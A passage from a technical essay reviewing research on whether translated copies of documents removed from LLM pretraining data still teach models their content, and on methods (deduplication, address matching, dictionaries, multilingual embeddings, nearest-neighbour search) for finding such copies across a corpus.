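In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this timing matters. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and added the contents of a translation test at chosen points. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. When 100 copies of the German–English test were added early in the 8-billion-parameter model's training,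 its score on that test rose by about 70 points, but the gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. The effect at the end of training was larger when the test was added late.

For this reason, Kocyigit and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning studies exaggerate the effect of contamination. Contamination had the largest final effect, however, when the copies were spread evenly through training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so several copies of a translated web page would also be spread out.

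Their study includes a case similar to removing an English document but keeping its translation. For each test item, some models saw only the original sentence or only its translation. This made little consistent difference to their scores, and 100 copies worked no better than one. When models saw the original and translation together, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Even when the team placed the two in separate parts of the training data, they helped more than the translation alone, especially in the larger model, which could evidently connect some pairs of texts it had never seen side by side.

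Translating a sentence differs from recalling a fact, so the comparison is loose. The result for languages missing from the corpus probably applies more directly. The team added test sentences in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba to a corpus for which they had chosen no other text in those languages. Even 100 copies changed the final scores by less than one point. A stray Yoruba copy in an otherwise English and Spanish corpus would probably teach a model of that size very little.

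### Facts that stay in one language

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote varied documents about each one in several languages. They mixed these documents into the pretraining data of bilingual models, dividing the facts into 16 groups that differed in how often they appeared in each language. One group appeared 20 times in English and never in Arabic, and another appeared 100 times in English and 1,000 times in Arabic. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages.

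To compare the value of the two kinds of exposure, the team fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (documents in A) + β_B × (documents in B)

and divided β_B by β_A. A ratio of 100% would mean that reading a fact in Arabic helps with an English question as much as reading it in English does. The table gives the ratio averaged over both directions.

| Languages | Parameters | Value of a document in the other language | Documents needed to match one in the same language |
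|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 111 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 53 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 17 |

The last column is 100 divided by the percentage and is only a rough estimate. Random error pushed some of the study's other ratios below zero, so the two smallest values could well be zero. Accuracy also rose steeply with the first copies and more slowly after that, which a straight line can't capture. The results still show that these models learned the facts but mostly could not use them in the other language.

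Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to a lack of shared tokens. They trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that they used separate sets of tokens, so "bicycle" in one copy shared no tokens with "bicycle" in the other. The models transferred no knowledge between the copies, even with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English word of similar meaning, keeping the Arabic word order, the ratio for the smaller model rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters didn't help, so the shared tokens also need to share a meaning.

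A model might therefore learn more from a Spanish translation than from an Arabic one. Spanish shares the Latin alphabet and many related words with English, such as "flocculation" and *floculación* in the brewing guide, and species names are identical in both. Yao and colleagues' results also favour European languages, though their German scores are a reason not to rely on this. The content of a technical document might transfer more easily than that of ordinary prose because of its names and borrowed terms, but neither study tested this.

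In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed real facts from the training data instead of adding invented ones. They trained an English model further on Persian, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each. In one run, they first deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of a fact. The table shows how often the model chose the right answer in Persian for facts it knew in English.

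| Persian training data | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that named the subject | 39.9% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

The model without Persian training sets a floor, which is a little above the 20% that guessing yields. Knowledge from English recovered roughly two fifths of the distance from that floor to the score with complete data:

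(39.9 − 27.5) ÷ (59.7 − 27.5) ≈ 39%

This is much more transfer than in the experiment with invented facts, but it depended on how common the subject was in English. Subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46–51%, while those with fewer than 1,000 stayed close to the floor. The details that make a developer remove a document are more likely to resemble the rare subjects. The transfer here was also from a large English corpus into Persian, while learning English content from a translated copy would require transfer in the opposite direction.

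Oji and colleagues also found that deleting the sentences that state a fact isn't enough to keep a model from learning it. When they removed only sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the score was 48.9%, and they suspect that the model inferred the facts from neighbouring sentences. Half a translated guide, like the Polish forum member's post, might still teach a model something that the remaining sentences never state.

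Models in general use show a similar weakness. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. According to Oji and colleagues, even large models did poorly when the question was in another language, and larger models recalled more overall but were not much better at transferring knowledge between languages. The test excludes science and other general knowledge by design, so its results may not hold for technical text. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) also concludes that models often memorise facts separately in each language.

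Some knowledge transfers between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts best, but answer some questions about rare facts in other languages mainly through transfer. Abbas and colleagues cite *OWL* (2025), in which Srivastava and colleagues found that models can recall memorised English text when prompted in another language, including languages with less training text. *OWL* concerns world literature, and a corpus may contain many copies of a famous novel. It also tests recall of English text through other languages, whereas the risk here is that a model learns from a foreign text and answers in English.

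### Asking in the language of the copy

A Spanish copy may add a lot to a model's answers in Spanish even if it adds little to its answers in English. In the experiment with invented facts, accuracy in each language rose with the number of documents in that language. The language barrier therefore mostly affects people who ask only in English, since a user can translate a question into Spanish, ask it, and translate the answer back.

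*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a fact may be easier to reach in one language than in another, and reports that searching across languages improved knowledge transfer in every model tested.

This also affects how developers should check their filters. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, an English test, to measure its filtered models' knowledge. If a multilingual model had learned from Spanish copies, its score on the English test might barely change while its Spanish answers improved. To find out, a developer would have to translate the test into each major language of the corpus and check the translations for accuracy.

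### How many copies does a model need?

No experiment described here measured what a model learns from a single machine-translated page in pretraining. The smallest nonzero number of documents per invented fact was 20. In Kocyigit and colleagues' study, even one copy of a test item could raise the larger model's scores if the training data contained both languages, and the effect was largest when the pair appeared in the test's format. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on every question 36 times.

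The table uses the measured ratios to estimate roughly how many English documents would help as much with an English question as the translated copies do. The estimate assumes that each copy states the fact once, that every language transfers at the rate measured for Arabic, and that the copies' effects are additive.

| Copies in the training data | English equivalent at 0.9% | English equivalent at 5.9% |
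|---|---|---|
| One Spanish copy, used once | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| One Spanish copy, used ten times | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 57 translations across 36 languages | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Penedo and colleagues recommend at most ten repetitions of a document in FineWeb2, and a document can have up to 57 translated versions in MultiSynt/MT. By this estimate, ordinary web copies have little effect on English answers, and a bulk-translated corpus has a moderate effect. For a question in Spanish, the copy repeated ten times counts as ten documents, although a model probably learns less from reading one text ten times than from reading ten differently worded texts.

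The first section used an invented 25% chance that a model learns from a copy that reaches it. That is probably too high for an English question about a fact that appears only in one Spanish copy, but it could be too low for a Spanish question about something that many copies mention.

Counting copies of a fact makes more sense than counting copies of a document. Suppose twelve removed documents explain the same pruning technique, and each has two Spanish translations in the corpus. The model then trains on 24 Spanish explanations of the technique, even though no document has more than two copies.

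## How can a translated copy be recognised?

A developer that still has a removed English document can search for translations of it by comparing meaning instead of exact wording. In a test on French pages from the same websites as their English originals, one method found 98.5% of the known pairs. Recall is much lower in many other languages, and nobody appears to have published a recall figure for scientific documents or for copies on unrelated sites.

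### Why ordinary deduplication fails

The share of word runs that MinHash estimates is called *Jaccard similarity*. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, it is the number of runs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Calculating J for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' minimums match only if that run occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore J, and the share of matches across many hash functions estimates it. FineWeb2 uses 112 hash functions.

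Take this sentence from the pruning guide:

> Prune the apple tree in late winter before the buds begin to open.

The table compares the original sentence with three other versions. The first replaces "begin" with "start". The second is a Spanish translation, "Pode el manzano a finales del invierno, antes de que empiecen a abrirse las yemas." The third is that translation translated back into English, "Prune the apple tree at the end of winter, before the buds start to open."

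| Compared with | J, two-word runs | J, five-word runs | Expected agreements out of 112, five-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 | 56 |
| Spanish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish put back into English | 7 ÷ 19 = 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The English and Spanish sentences share no words, so shorter runs wouldn't help. Technical text overlaps slightly more, but even with two-word runs, J for the brewing paragraph and its translation is only about 0.02, far too low for MinHash. The last row shows that translating the copy back into English is enough only if the comparison tolerates different wording.

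### Matching web addresses

The method that takes the least computation compares pages' addresses instead of their text. *CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 68 Common Crawl archives. It first kept one page per address, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, and used a classifier to identify each page's language. It then deleted language codes and names from the addresses. If the garden centre's pages end in "/en/pruning" and "/es/pruning", both become "/pruning", and the two pages form a pair. *CCAligned* also accepted pairs in which only one address had a code, since many sites leave the code out for their main language. It discarded a match if a code disagreed with the language the classifier had identified.

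This produced 392 million pairs, 100 million of them with an English page. Twelve annotators checked 180 English pairs in six languages. Three people judged each pair, and a majority accepted 84.4% of the pairs. In 40% of the rejected cases, the page had changed since the crawl or now redirected elsewhere. In another 20%, one page was much shorter than the other but had the same message. A second round of judgments on these cases raised precision to 94.5%. The shorter pages are worth keeping in a hazard search because a shortened translation can still contain the dangerous part.

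Address matching misses many translated pairs. In a test reported in *CDA* (Vu and Moschitti, 2021), it found 67.9% of 1,624 known English–French pairs. Sites don't all use standard language codes. Czech pages, for example, may have "cs", "cz", "ces" or "cesky" in their addresses, and the software misses the pair if the code isn't on its list. It also misses the pair if the garden centre translates the word "pruning" in the address. It only compares pages within one site, so it can't find the content farm's copy or the Polish forum post.

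### Translating words with a dictionary

Vu and Moschitti's own method, also called CDA, compares the text of the pages. It needs a dictionary for each language, which software builds from existing translations or from word embeddings. For each foreign word, the dictionary gives the English word with the highest combined translation probability in both directions. The method then works as follows:

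1. Replace each word of the Spanish page with its English equivalent, without trying to form sentences.
2. Count how often each word occurs on the page.
3. Multiply each count by log(1 + N ÷ (1 + n)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words then count for more than common ones.
4. Scale each page's list of numbers to the same length, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The total is between 0 and 1, and a high total suggests a translation.

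The table gives recall on the 1,624 English–French pairs. It includes a method by Buck and Koehn that weights words in a similar way.

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Address matching | 67.9% |
| Buck and Koehn, French left untranslated | 90.3% |
| CDA with a dictionary | 90.4% |
| CDA with full machine translation | 91.0% |
| Buck and Koehn with full machine translation | 93.7% |

The second row is surprising because Buck and Koehn's method, without translating anything, found as many pairs as CDA did with a dictionary. English and French share many words, names and numbers, and pages were compared only with others on the same site, where a few rare shared words may be enough to pick out the right one. (Buck and Koehn's figures are averages over two parts of the data, so small differences mean little.) The result is encouraging for technical documents, which contain many names and numbers,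 but it also means that we can learn little from the test about how well the dictionary itself works.

Human reviewers judged 91.5% of 1,320 English–Turkish pairs from CDA to be correct. In a larger crawl with 28 languages other than English, a pipeline using CDA kept 222,283 pairs, compared with 159,343 using address matching. The CDA pipeline kept fewer pairs than address matching for Korean (136 against 913) and Thai (10 against 82), possibly because software had trouble splitting text in these languages into words that the dictionary contains.

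CDA could also be weak on the words that matter most in a removed document. Its best setting uses a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words per language, which probably leaves out most specialist terms. Using only one English equivalent for each word also causes errors. The Spanish *mosto* means wort in brewing but grape must in winemaking, so a dictionary that always chose "must" would lose one of the brewing guide's most distinctive words. The method ignores word order, so two different brewing guides can look alike.

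### Multilingual embeddings

With a multilingual embedding, no dictionary is necessary. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *WebFAQ* to find translations among 96 million questions and answers in 75 languages, taken from websites' help pages. They computed embeddings with LaBSE, a model built to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. They treated each question and its answer as one text and compared it only with texts in other languages on the same website. In one of their examples, the German version of an English help page has a translated web address, so matching addresses would miss the pair.

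The team first discarded all pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.80. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then scored the translation quality of a random 0.1% sample of the remaining pairs, and the team counted pairs that scored 85 or more out of 100 as correct. At a final similarity cut-off of 0.90, 95% of the sampled pairs were correct by this standard, and about 1.5 million pairs remained in total.

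The 95% figure measures precision and relies on a model's judgment of short texts. Dinzinger and colleagues don't report recall. They removed near-duplicates within each language beforehand because these had produced an enormous number of candidate pairs. A cut-off of 0.90 would probably be less precise without the restriction to one website, since each text would have far more chances of a false match.

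Some embedding models also work much better in certain languages than in others. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) tested four recent models on collections of documents in English and one other language. One of them, multilingual-E5-base, scored 59.0 on a measure based on the top ten results when the questions were in English and the documents were in English and Spanish. It scored 0.5 when the questions were in Chinese and the documents were in English and Chinese. Further training that used translated documents raised these scores to 65.6 and 55.9. Matching a question to a document is a different task from finding a translated copy, but a developer should still test an embedding model in each language before relying on it.

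### A threshold that adapts to the text

Even within one language, the same cosine similarity can indicate a translation for one text but not for another. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) illustrates this with two French sentences and the four English sentences closest to each.

| French sentence | Cosines of the four closest English sentences | Correct translation |
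|---|---|---|
| A list of farm products such as tea, rice and silk | 0.818, 0.817, 0.814, 0.808 | None of them |
| A remark that some things can safely be ignored | 0.737, 0.499, 0.498, 0.488 | The first |

Any fixed threshold low enough to accept the correct translation, which scores 0.737, also accepts four wrong ones. Many English sentences list crops, so they are all fairly close to the French list and none is clearly the closest.

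Artetxe and Schwenk therefore divide the cosine by the average cosine to nearby texts:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) ÷ ½(m(x) + m(y))

Here m(x) is the average cosine between x and its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language, and m(y) is the same for y. The published example gives neighbours only for the French sentences. If the English sentences' neighbours have the same averages, the best match for each French sentence scores

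farm products: 0.818 ÷ 0.814 ≈ 1.00

safely ignored: 0.737 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 1.33

A threshold of 1.06, the one used for CCMatrix, now rejects the wrong match and accepts the right one.

In a collection of English and German sentences, of which 2–3% had a translation, the margin raised precision from 78.9% to 95.2% and recall from 75.1% to 94.4%. Artetxe and Schwenk chose the thresholds on the same sentences, which inflates the scores of both methods, but the margin also reached an F1 score of 95.6% on separate test sentences. Translated copies of removed documents are presumably much rarer than 2–3% of a corpus, so precision would be lower in a real search.

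### When one document has many copies

The margin works less well for removed documents that have many translations into the same language. If the pruning guide has many Spanish translations, they are all neighbours of the English original, so they raise the average and lower each other's scores. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) foresaw this problem and raised *k* from 4 to 16 in *CCMatrix*, which describes an early version of the collection that Thompson and colleagues analysed.

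In the table, every English version of the guide has a cosine of 0.90 with every Spanish version, and all other neighbours are at 0.60. **These values are invented.**

| Spanish versions | English versions | Margin with k = 4 | Margin with k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the search misses all twenty Spanish copies, although each is an excellent match. The formula ignores exact duplicates among the neighbours, but it still counts different translations and lightly edited reposts separately. Artetxe and Schwenk acknowledge that their score penalises sentences with many paraphrases, but they expect this to do little harm. That expectation is reasonable when collecting examples to train translation software, because a few missing sentences hardly matter. A hazard search, however, would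 miss the documents that occur most often in the training data.

A developer could avoid this problem by also accepting any pair with a very high cosine, whatever its margin, and reviewing the extra matches. The developer should also allow a document to belong to more than one pair. These systems commonly limit each document to one, as CDA's evaluation and *CCAligned*'s text-based tests do. Under that limit, the search would return one Spanish copy of the guide and leave the others in the corpus.

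### Translating first, then comparing

Another approach is to translate everything into English and use an English embedding model, which may work better than a multilingual one. *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies* (Pasch, Petridis and Cutura, 2024) compared the two approaches on about 112,000 online job advertisements in 24 languages, which cleaning reduced to 61,500 different texts. For each text, the software retrieved the 100 with the closest embeddings and marked those within a set distance as duplicates.

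One method for finding job advertisements with the same content in different words or languages translates them with Google Translate and then applies an English model. It reached an F1 score of 82%, compared with 60% for a multilingual model. The multilingual model did worst in less widely used languages. For example, it wrongly matched a Lithuanian advertisement for a shift manager with one for a production worker. Adding rules based on company names, languages and locations raised the translation method's score to 89%.

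The gap is hard to interpret for several reasons. The duplicates include reworded advertisements in the same language, so the scores don't measure cross-lingual matching alone. Pasch and colleagues report no separate precision or recall. The two approaches also used different embedding models, and the English one may have been better. During cleaning, the team kept only the basic Latin characters, which would strip the accents from Lithuanian and delete most of a Greek or Bulgarian text. This could have affected the two approaches differently.

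In CDA's English–French test, full translation raised recall by less than one percentage point compared with a dictionary. The benefit of translation probably depends on the language and on how good the alternative is.

A developer could also translate the removed documents into the languages of the corpus, which would involve far fewer texts than translating the corpus into English. For example, the developer would translate the pruning guide into Spanish and search for Spanish documents that resemble the translation. A copy made with different translation software would contain some different words, so this search also needs embeddings or a much looser overlap threshold than deduplication normally uses.

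### Long documents and partial copies

Most of these methods work best on short texts. The English model in Pasch and colleagues' study can process at most 384 tokens, so it cut an average of 540 tokens from the end of 43% of the advertisements. A scientific paper is much longer, and the details that led to its removal may be near the end.

Models with no strict limit can also perform poorly. El-Kishky and colleagues used LASER, an embedding tool for 93 languages, to match pages within each website by their text. They compared three ways to represent a page: one embedding of the whole text, the plain average of its sentence embeddings, and an average that gives more weight to long sentences and less to those repeated across the site, such as menu text. The table shows the recall of each method, treating the pairs found by address matching as the correct answers.

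| Language | Whole text | Average of sentences | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Thai | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Some of the reference answers are wrong because address matching makes mistakes, but that can't explain such large differences between languages. El-Kishky and colleagues suspect that the whole-text embedding did badly because LASER was trained on single sentences and menus at the top of a page can dominate the result.

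Averaging still loses the order of the sentences. Thompson and Koehn (2020), in *Exploiting Sentence Order in Document Alignment*, keep it by computing 16 weighted sums of the sentence embeddings, each emphasising a different part of the document, and joining them into one long list. The parts overlap, so an advertisement at the top of one version doesn't throw off the comparison. For each French page, the software finds the 32 English pages with the closest lists. It then matches each candidate sentence by sentence, in order, and calculates

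score = (sum of the similarities of matched sentences) ÷ (matched pairs + unmatched sentences)

The full formula also multiplies each similarity by the probability that both sentences are in the expected languages. Without this factor, an English page could match an untranslated copy of itself.

This method found 98.5% of 2,402 known English–French page pairs from 203 websites, and its first stage alone found 97.1%. The best earlier system found 96.2%. For these figures, a near-identical version of the correct page counted as a success, and the search was again limited to pages on the same site.

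Sentence order is useful because two texts on one subject can be similar without either being a translation. In *Building and Aligning Comparable Corpora* (2025), software paired news articles from two broadcasters by the events they covered, and 305 of 360 pairs were correct. In a hazard search, many such pairs would be false matches. A copy should follow its original sentence by sentence, but two independent reports rarely match that closely. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports a similar benefit for matching single words. Recall fell when the software could match a word with any other in a whole document, because there were too many plausible matches, and improved when the search was limited to a smaller region.

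However, Thompson and Koehn's score penalises partial copies, because every unmatched sentence counts as zero. *Extracting Parallel Paragraphs from Common Crawl* (2018) describes another score with the same drawback, which multiplies the similarity of two documents by

exp(−(r − μ)² ÷ 2σ²)

where *r* is the ratio of their lengths, μ the expected ratio and σ its standard deviation. If μ is 1.1 and σ is 0.2, a copy of half the guide, with a ratio of 0.55, keeps only 2% of its score.

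A better approach for removed documents is to count matching sentences and look at two shares, the share of the original that has been copied and the share of the page that is copied text. Suppose the pruning guide has 100 sentences and matched sentences have an average similarity of 0.85. **The counts in the table are invented.**

| Page | Sentences on the page | Matched sentences | Share of the original | Share of the page | Thompson and Koehn's score |
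|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Half the guide in a forum post | 50 | 45 | 45% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Half the guide inside a long page | 400 | 45 | 45% | 11% | 0.08 |
| Ten-sentence summary | 10 | 2 | 2% | 20% | 0.02 |

A rule that flags any page with at least ten matched sentences and at least 30% in either share column would catch the first three pages. It would miss the summary, which has almost no sentences in common with the guide. The embedding of the whole summary might be close to that of the guide's introduction, but it might be just as close to that of any other text about pruning. A hazard filter that works in the summary's language has a better chance of catching it. The rule would also miss a very short extract, even if it contained the one dangerous detail.

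Several matching sentences are more reliable evidence of a copy than one. If each sentence on an unrelated 100-sentence page has a 1% chance of matching by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more matches is below one in ten million. The true chance is higher because pages on the same subject share stock phrases, which makes mistakes cluster. Ignoring sentences that occur on many pages would reduce these mistakes.

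When sentence-by-sentence comparison is too slow, the developer can cut each document into overlapping pieces, compute one embedding per piece, and count matching pieces instead of matching sentences. If the pieces are 300 words long and start every 150 words, any passage of up to 150 words fits inside at least one piece.

### Why machine translations may be easier to find

LASER tends to score machine translations higher than human ones. This bias complicated the estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated, but it can help identify translated copies. Thompson and colleagues took sentences that had been translated by professionals and by five online systems from 2022, then measured the cosine between each translation and its source. The figures here are cosines multiplied by 100.

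| Direction | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| English to Japanese | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| French to German | 90.5 | 91.4 |

Across seven directions, machine translations were on average about 2.8 points closer to the source than human translations. Thompson and colleagues think this is because LASER was built from a small translation model. At a threshold of 88, a typical machine translation from English into German would pass and a typical human one would not. Recall figures based on human translations may therefore be slightly too low for machine-translated copies.

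This advantage is smaller than the difference between languages, since even machine translations into Japanese were further from their source than human translations into German. The test didn't include the older software that produced much of the web's machine-translated text, and it doesn't show that machine translations have the same advantage with LaBSE or newer embedding models.

### Do plagiarism checkers already do this?

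Universities and publishers have a similar problem, because a student or author can translate someone else's paper and submit it as original work. *Deep Investigation of Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods* (Ferrero and Schwab, 2017) compares detection methods in six language pairs, on texts of two sizes. Ferrero worked at Compilatio, which sells plagiarism detection. *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues, 2023) uses multilingual thesauri to find possible sources, then compares the texts in detail with a multilingual language model. The method doesn't translate the texts, and the paper reports the best results at the time for French, Russian and Armenian.

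The plagiarism checkers available to users did worse. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) tested several with texts translated between English, French and Arabic, and none found a source in its original language. Some may have improved since, but no newer test of such products on translated scientific papers seems to be public.

Some of the checkers flagged French text translated from English Wikipedia because they matched it to other French translations of the same articles already online. This is some evidence for translating the removed document before searching for copies, since software that compares text in only one language can use one translation to find another.

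## Can the search be run over a whole corpus?

A developer with a list of removed documents can probably search a whole web corpus for translations of them. Most of the computing time would go to embedding the text, which would take about 30,000 GPU-hours for 20 terabytes with a large model and far less with a small one. Nobody appears to have published such a search, so the evidence that it is feasible comes from projects that collected every translation they could find and from a study that searched training data for reworded test questions.

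### Two searches of different sizes

Finding every translation pair in a corpus takes far more comparisons than finding copies of known documents. For a corpus of *N* documents and a list of *M* removed ones, the numbers are roughly

all pairs: *N*² ÷ 2

copies of the removed documents: *M* × *N*

With a billion documents and a million removed ones, the second search needs 500 times fewer comparisons.

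CCMatrix is the best-known attempt at the larger task, though it matched sentences instead of documents. Schwenk and colleagues started from 32.7 billion different sentences in 38 languages and found 4.5 billion matching pairs. Japanese and Russian alone, with about 3 billion sentences each, gave 8.7 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. At the speed of an earlier project, one machine with eight GPUs would have needed more than six months for that language pair, so the team split the work into blocks and ran them in parallel. English had 8.7 billion sentences, too many to look up one by one in every other language, so the team searched in one direction only. For example, they looked up each German sentence among the English ones but not the reverse.

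The team tested the pairs by training translation software on them. The software did well, so most of the pairs were probably good, but this test doesn't measure how many translations the search missed.

*DocHPLT* (O'Brien, Malik and colleagues, 2025) matched whole documents. It extracted 124 million document pairs between English and 50 other languages from the 15 terabytes of cleaned text in HPLT v2. The pairs include 47.5 million English documents, with an average of 2.6 partners each. A developer that trains on HPLT v2 could run an English hazard filter on those English documents and delete the partners of any it flags, without running its own search. But *DocHPLT* doesn't report recall, so it is unclear how many copies this would leave. It also doesn't report how much computation the matching took.

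### Approximate search and what it misses

Uncompressed, Schwenk and colleagues' embeddings would have taken up about 130 terabytes, since each consisted of 1,024 four-byte numbers. They compressed each embedding to about 64 bytes by cutting it into segments and replacing each segment with a code for the most similar entry in a table. This reduced the total to about 2 terabytes. They also grouped each language's embeddings by similarity into 65,536 cells, so the software could look up a sentence by checking only the nearest cells.

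This is a form of *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which finds most of the closest embeddings without comparing the query with every one. It can miss a match that lies in an unchecked cell or that looks less similar after compression.

*NeuRoute* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) measured these losses on a billion benchmark vectors. Recall in the table is the share of the ten truly closest vectors that a search returns.

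| Method | Recall | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and compression | 63.9% at most | – |
| The same, then rechecking candidates against the full vectors | 90.8% | 1,406 |
| The same, set for higher recall | about 99.9% | 121 |
| NeuRoute, their own method | 90.3% | 2,414 |

CCMatrix used the type of index in the first row, and Schwenk and colleagues don't describe a rechecking step, so they may have missed many translations. They probably missed less than 36%, because a translation is often much closer to its original than the tenth-closest sentence is.

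A high-recall search for a million removed documents is practical, since it takes 2.3 hours at 121 queries a second. Another kind of index links each vector to its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query. *ANNLib* (2026) reports 98.8% recall with such indexes at the same scale. Results at this scale are fairly recent, since most tests used only about a million vectors until a few years ago, according to *Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2022).

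These tests measure how well an index finds close vectors, but the share of copies found also depends on the embedding model. If the model places 90% of the copies close enough to their originals, and the index returns 95% of those, the search finds 85.5% of the copies.

### A search for known test questions

The closest thing to a search for removed documents is a study of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (competitive programming), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (murder mysteries).

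Embedding the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team used 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters processed this in about two days on eight H100 chips. The team then compared each question with roughly 350 million pieces of text.

For MBPP and CodeForces, they took the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of these per question. A stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. But the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search for removed documents should also return many candidates for each document.

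The team also tested how many of the confirmed duplicates ordinary decontamination would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching runs of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash plus runs of 13 words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
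| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Embeddings did much better at separating duplicates from other text. In the team's sample, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A developer can't assume the same precision when searching for translated copies, because they may be rarer than these duplicates.

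To check the judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini recognised at least 96% of the pairs that were identical or stated the same task in other words. When the training text posed a more general problem that included the test question, Gemini missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their counts are too low. This is likely, but it depends on the second model having removed most of the false positives.

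Very few of the duplicates were translations, which is unsurprising in a mainly English corpus. In a sample of 2,350 confirmed pairs, 1.6% of the CodeForces pairs and 1.0% of the MBPP pairs were in different natural languages, about 30 pairs in all. One MBPP match across languages paired a task to sort a dictionary by value with code whose only description was a Chinese comment.

The study also defines a duplicate more broadly than a search for translated copies would. It counts a text if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test question. The largest group, 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP, had different problem statements but the same algorithm. A translation is closer to its original than these texts are to the test questions, so it may be easier to find if the embedding model handles the language well.

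### Training on the duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also checked whether training on duplicates affects test scores. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the MuSR mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, about as much as it did with exact copies. On MBPP, rewritten solutions raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1% on the half they covered, while exact copies raised it to 63.0%. Rewritten logic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points.

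Texts that were similar to the questions but not duplicates brought little or no gain on any of the three benchmarks. If this also holds for technical documents, deleting false matches in a hazard search does little to make the model safer.

The team designed a second experiment to use a realistic number of duplicates. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table shows accuracy on those mysteries and on 125 others after ten passes through the data.

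| Model | Tested on | No duplicates | Rewritten | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Same mysteries | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other mysteries | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Same mysteries | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other mysteries | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Same mysteries | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
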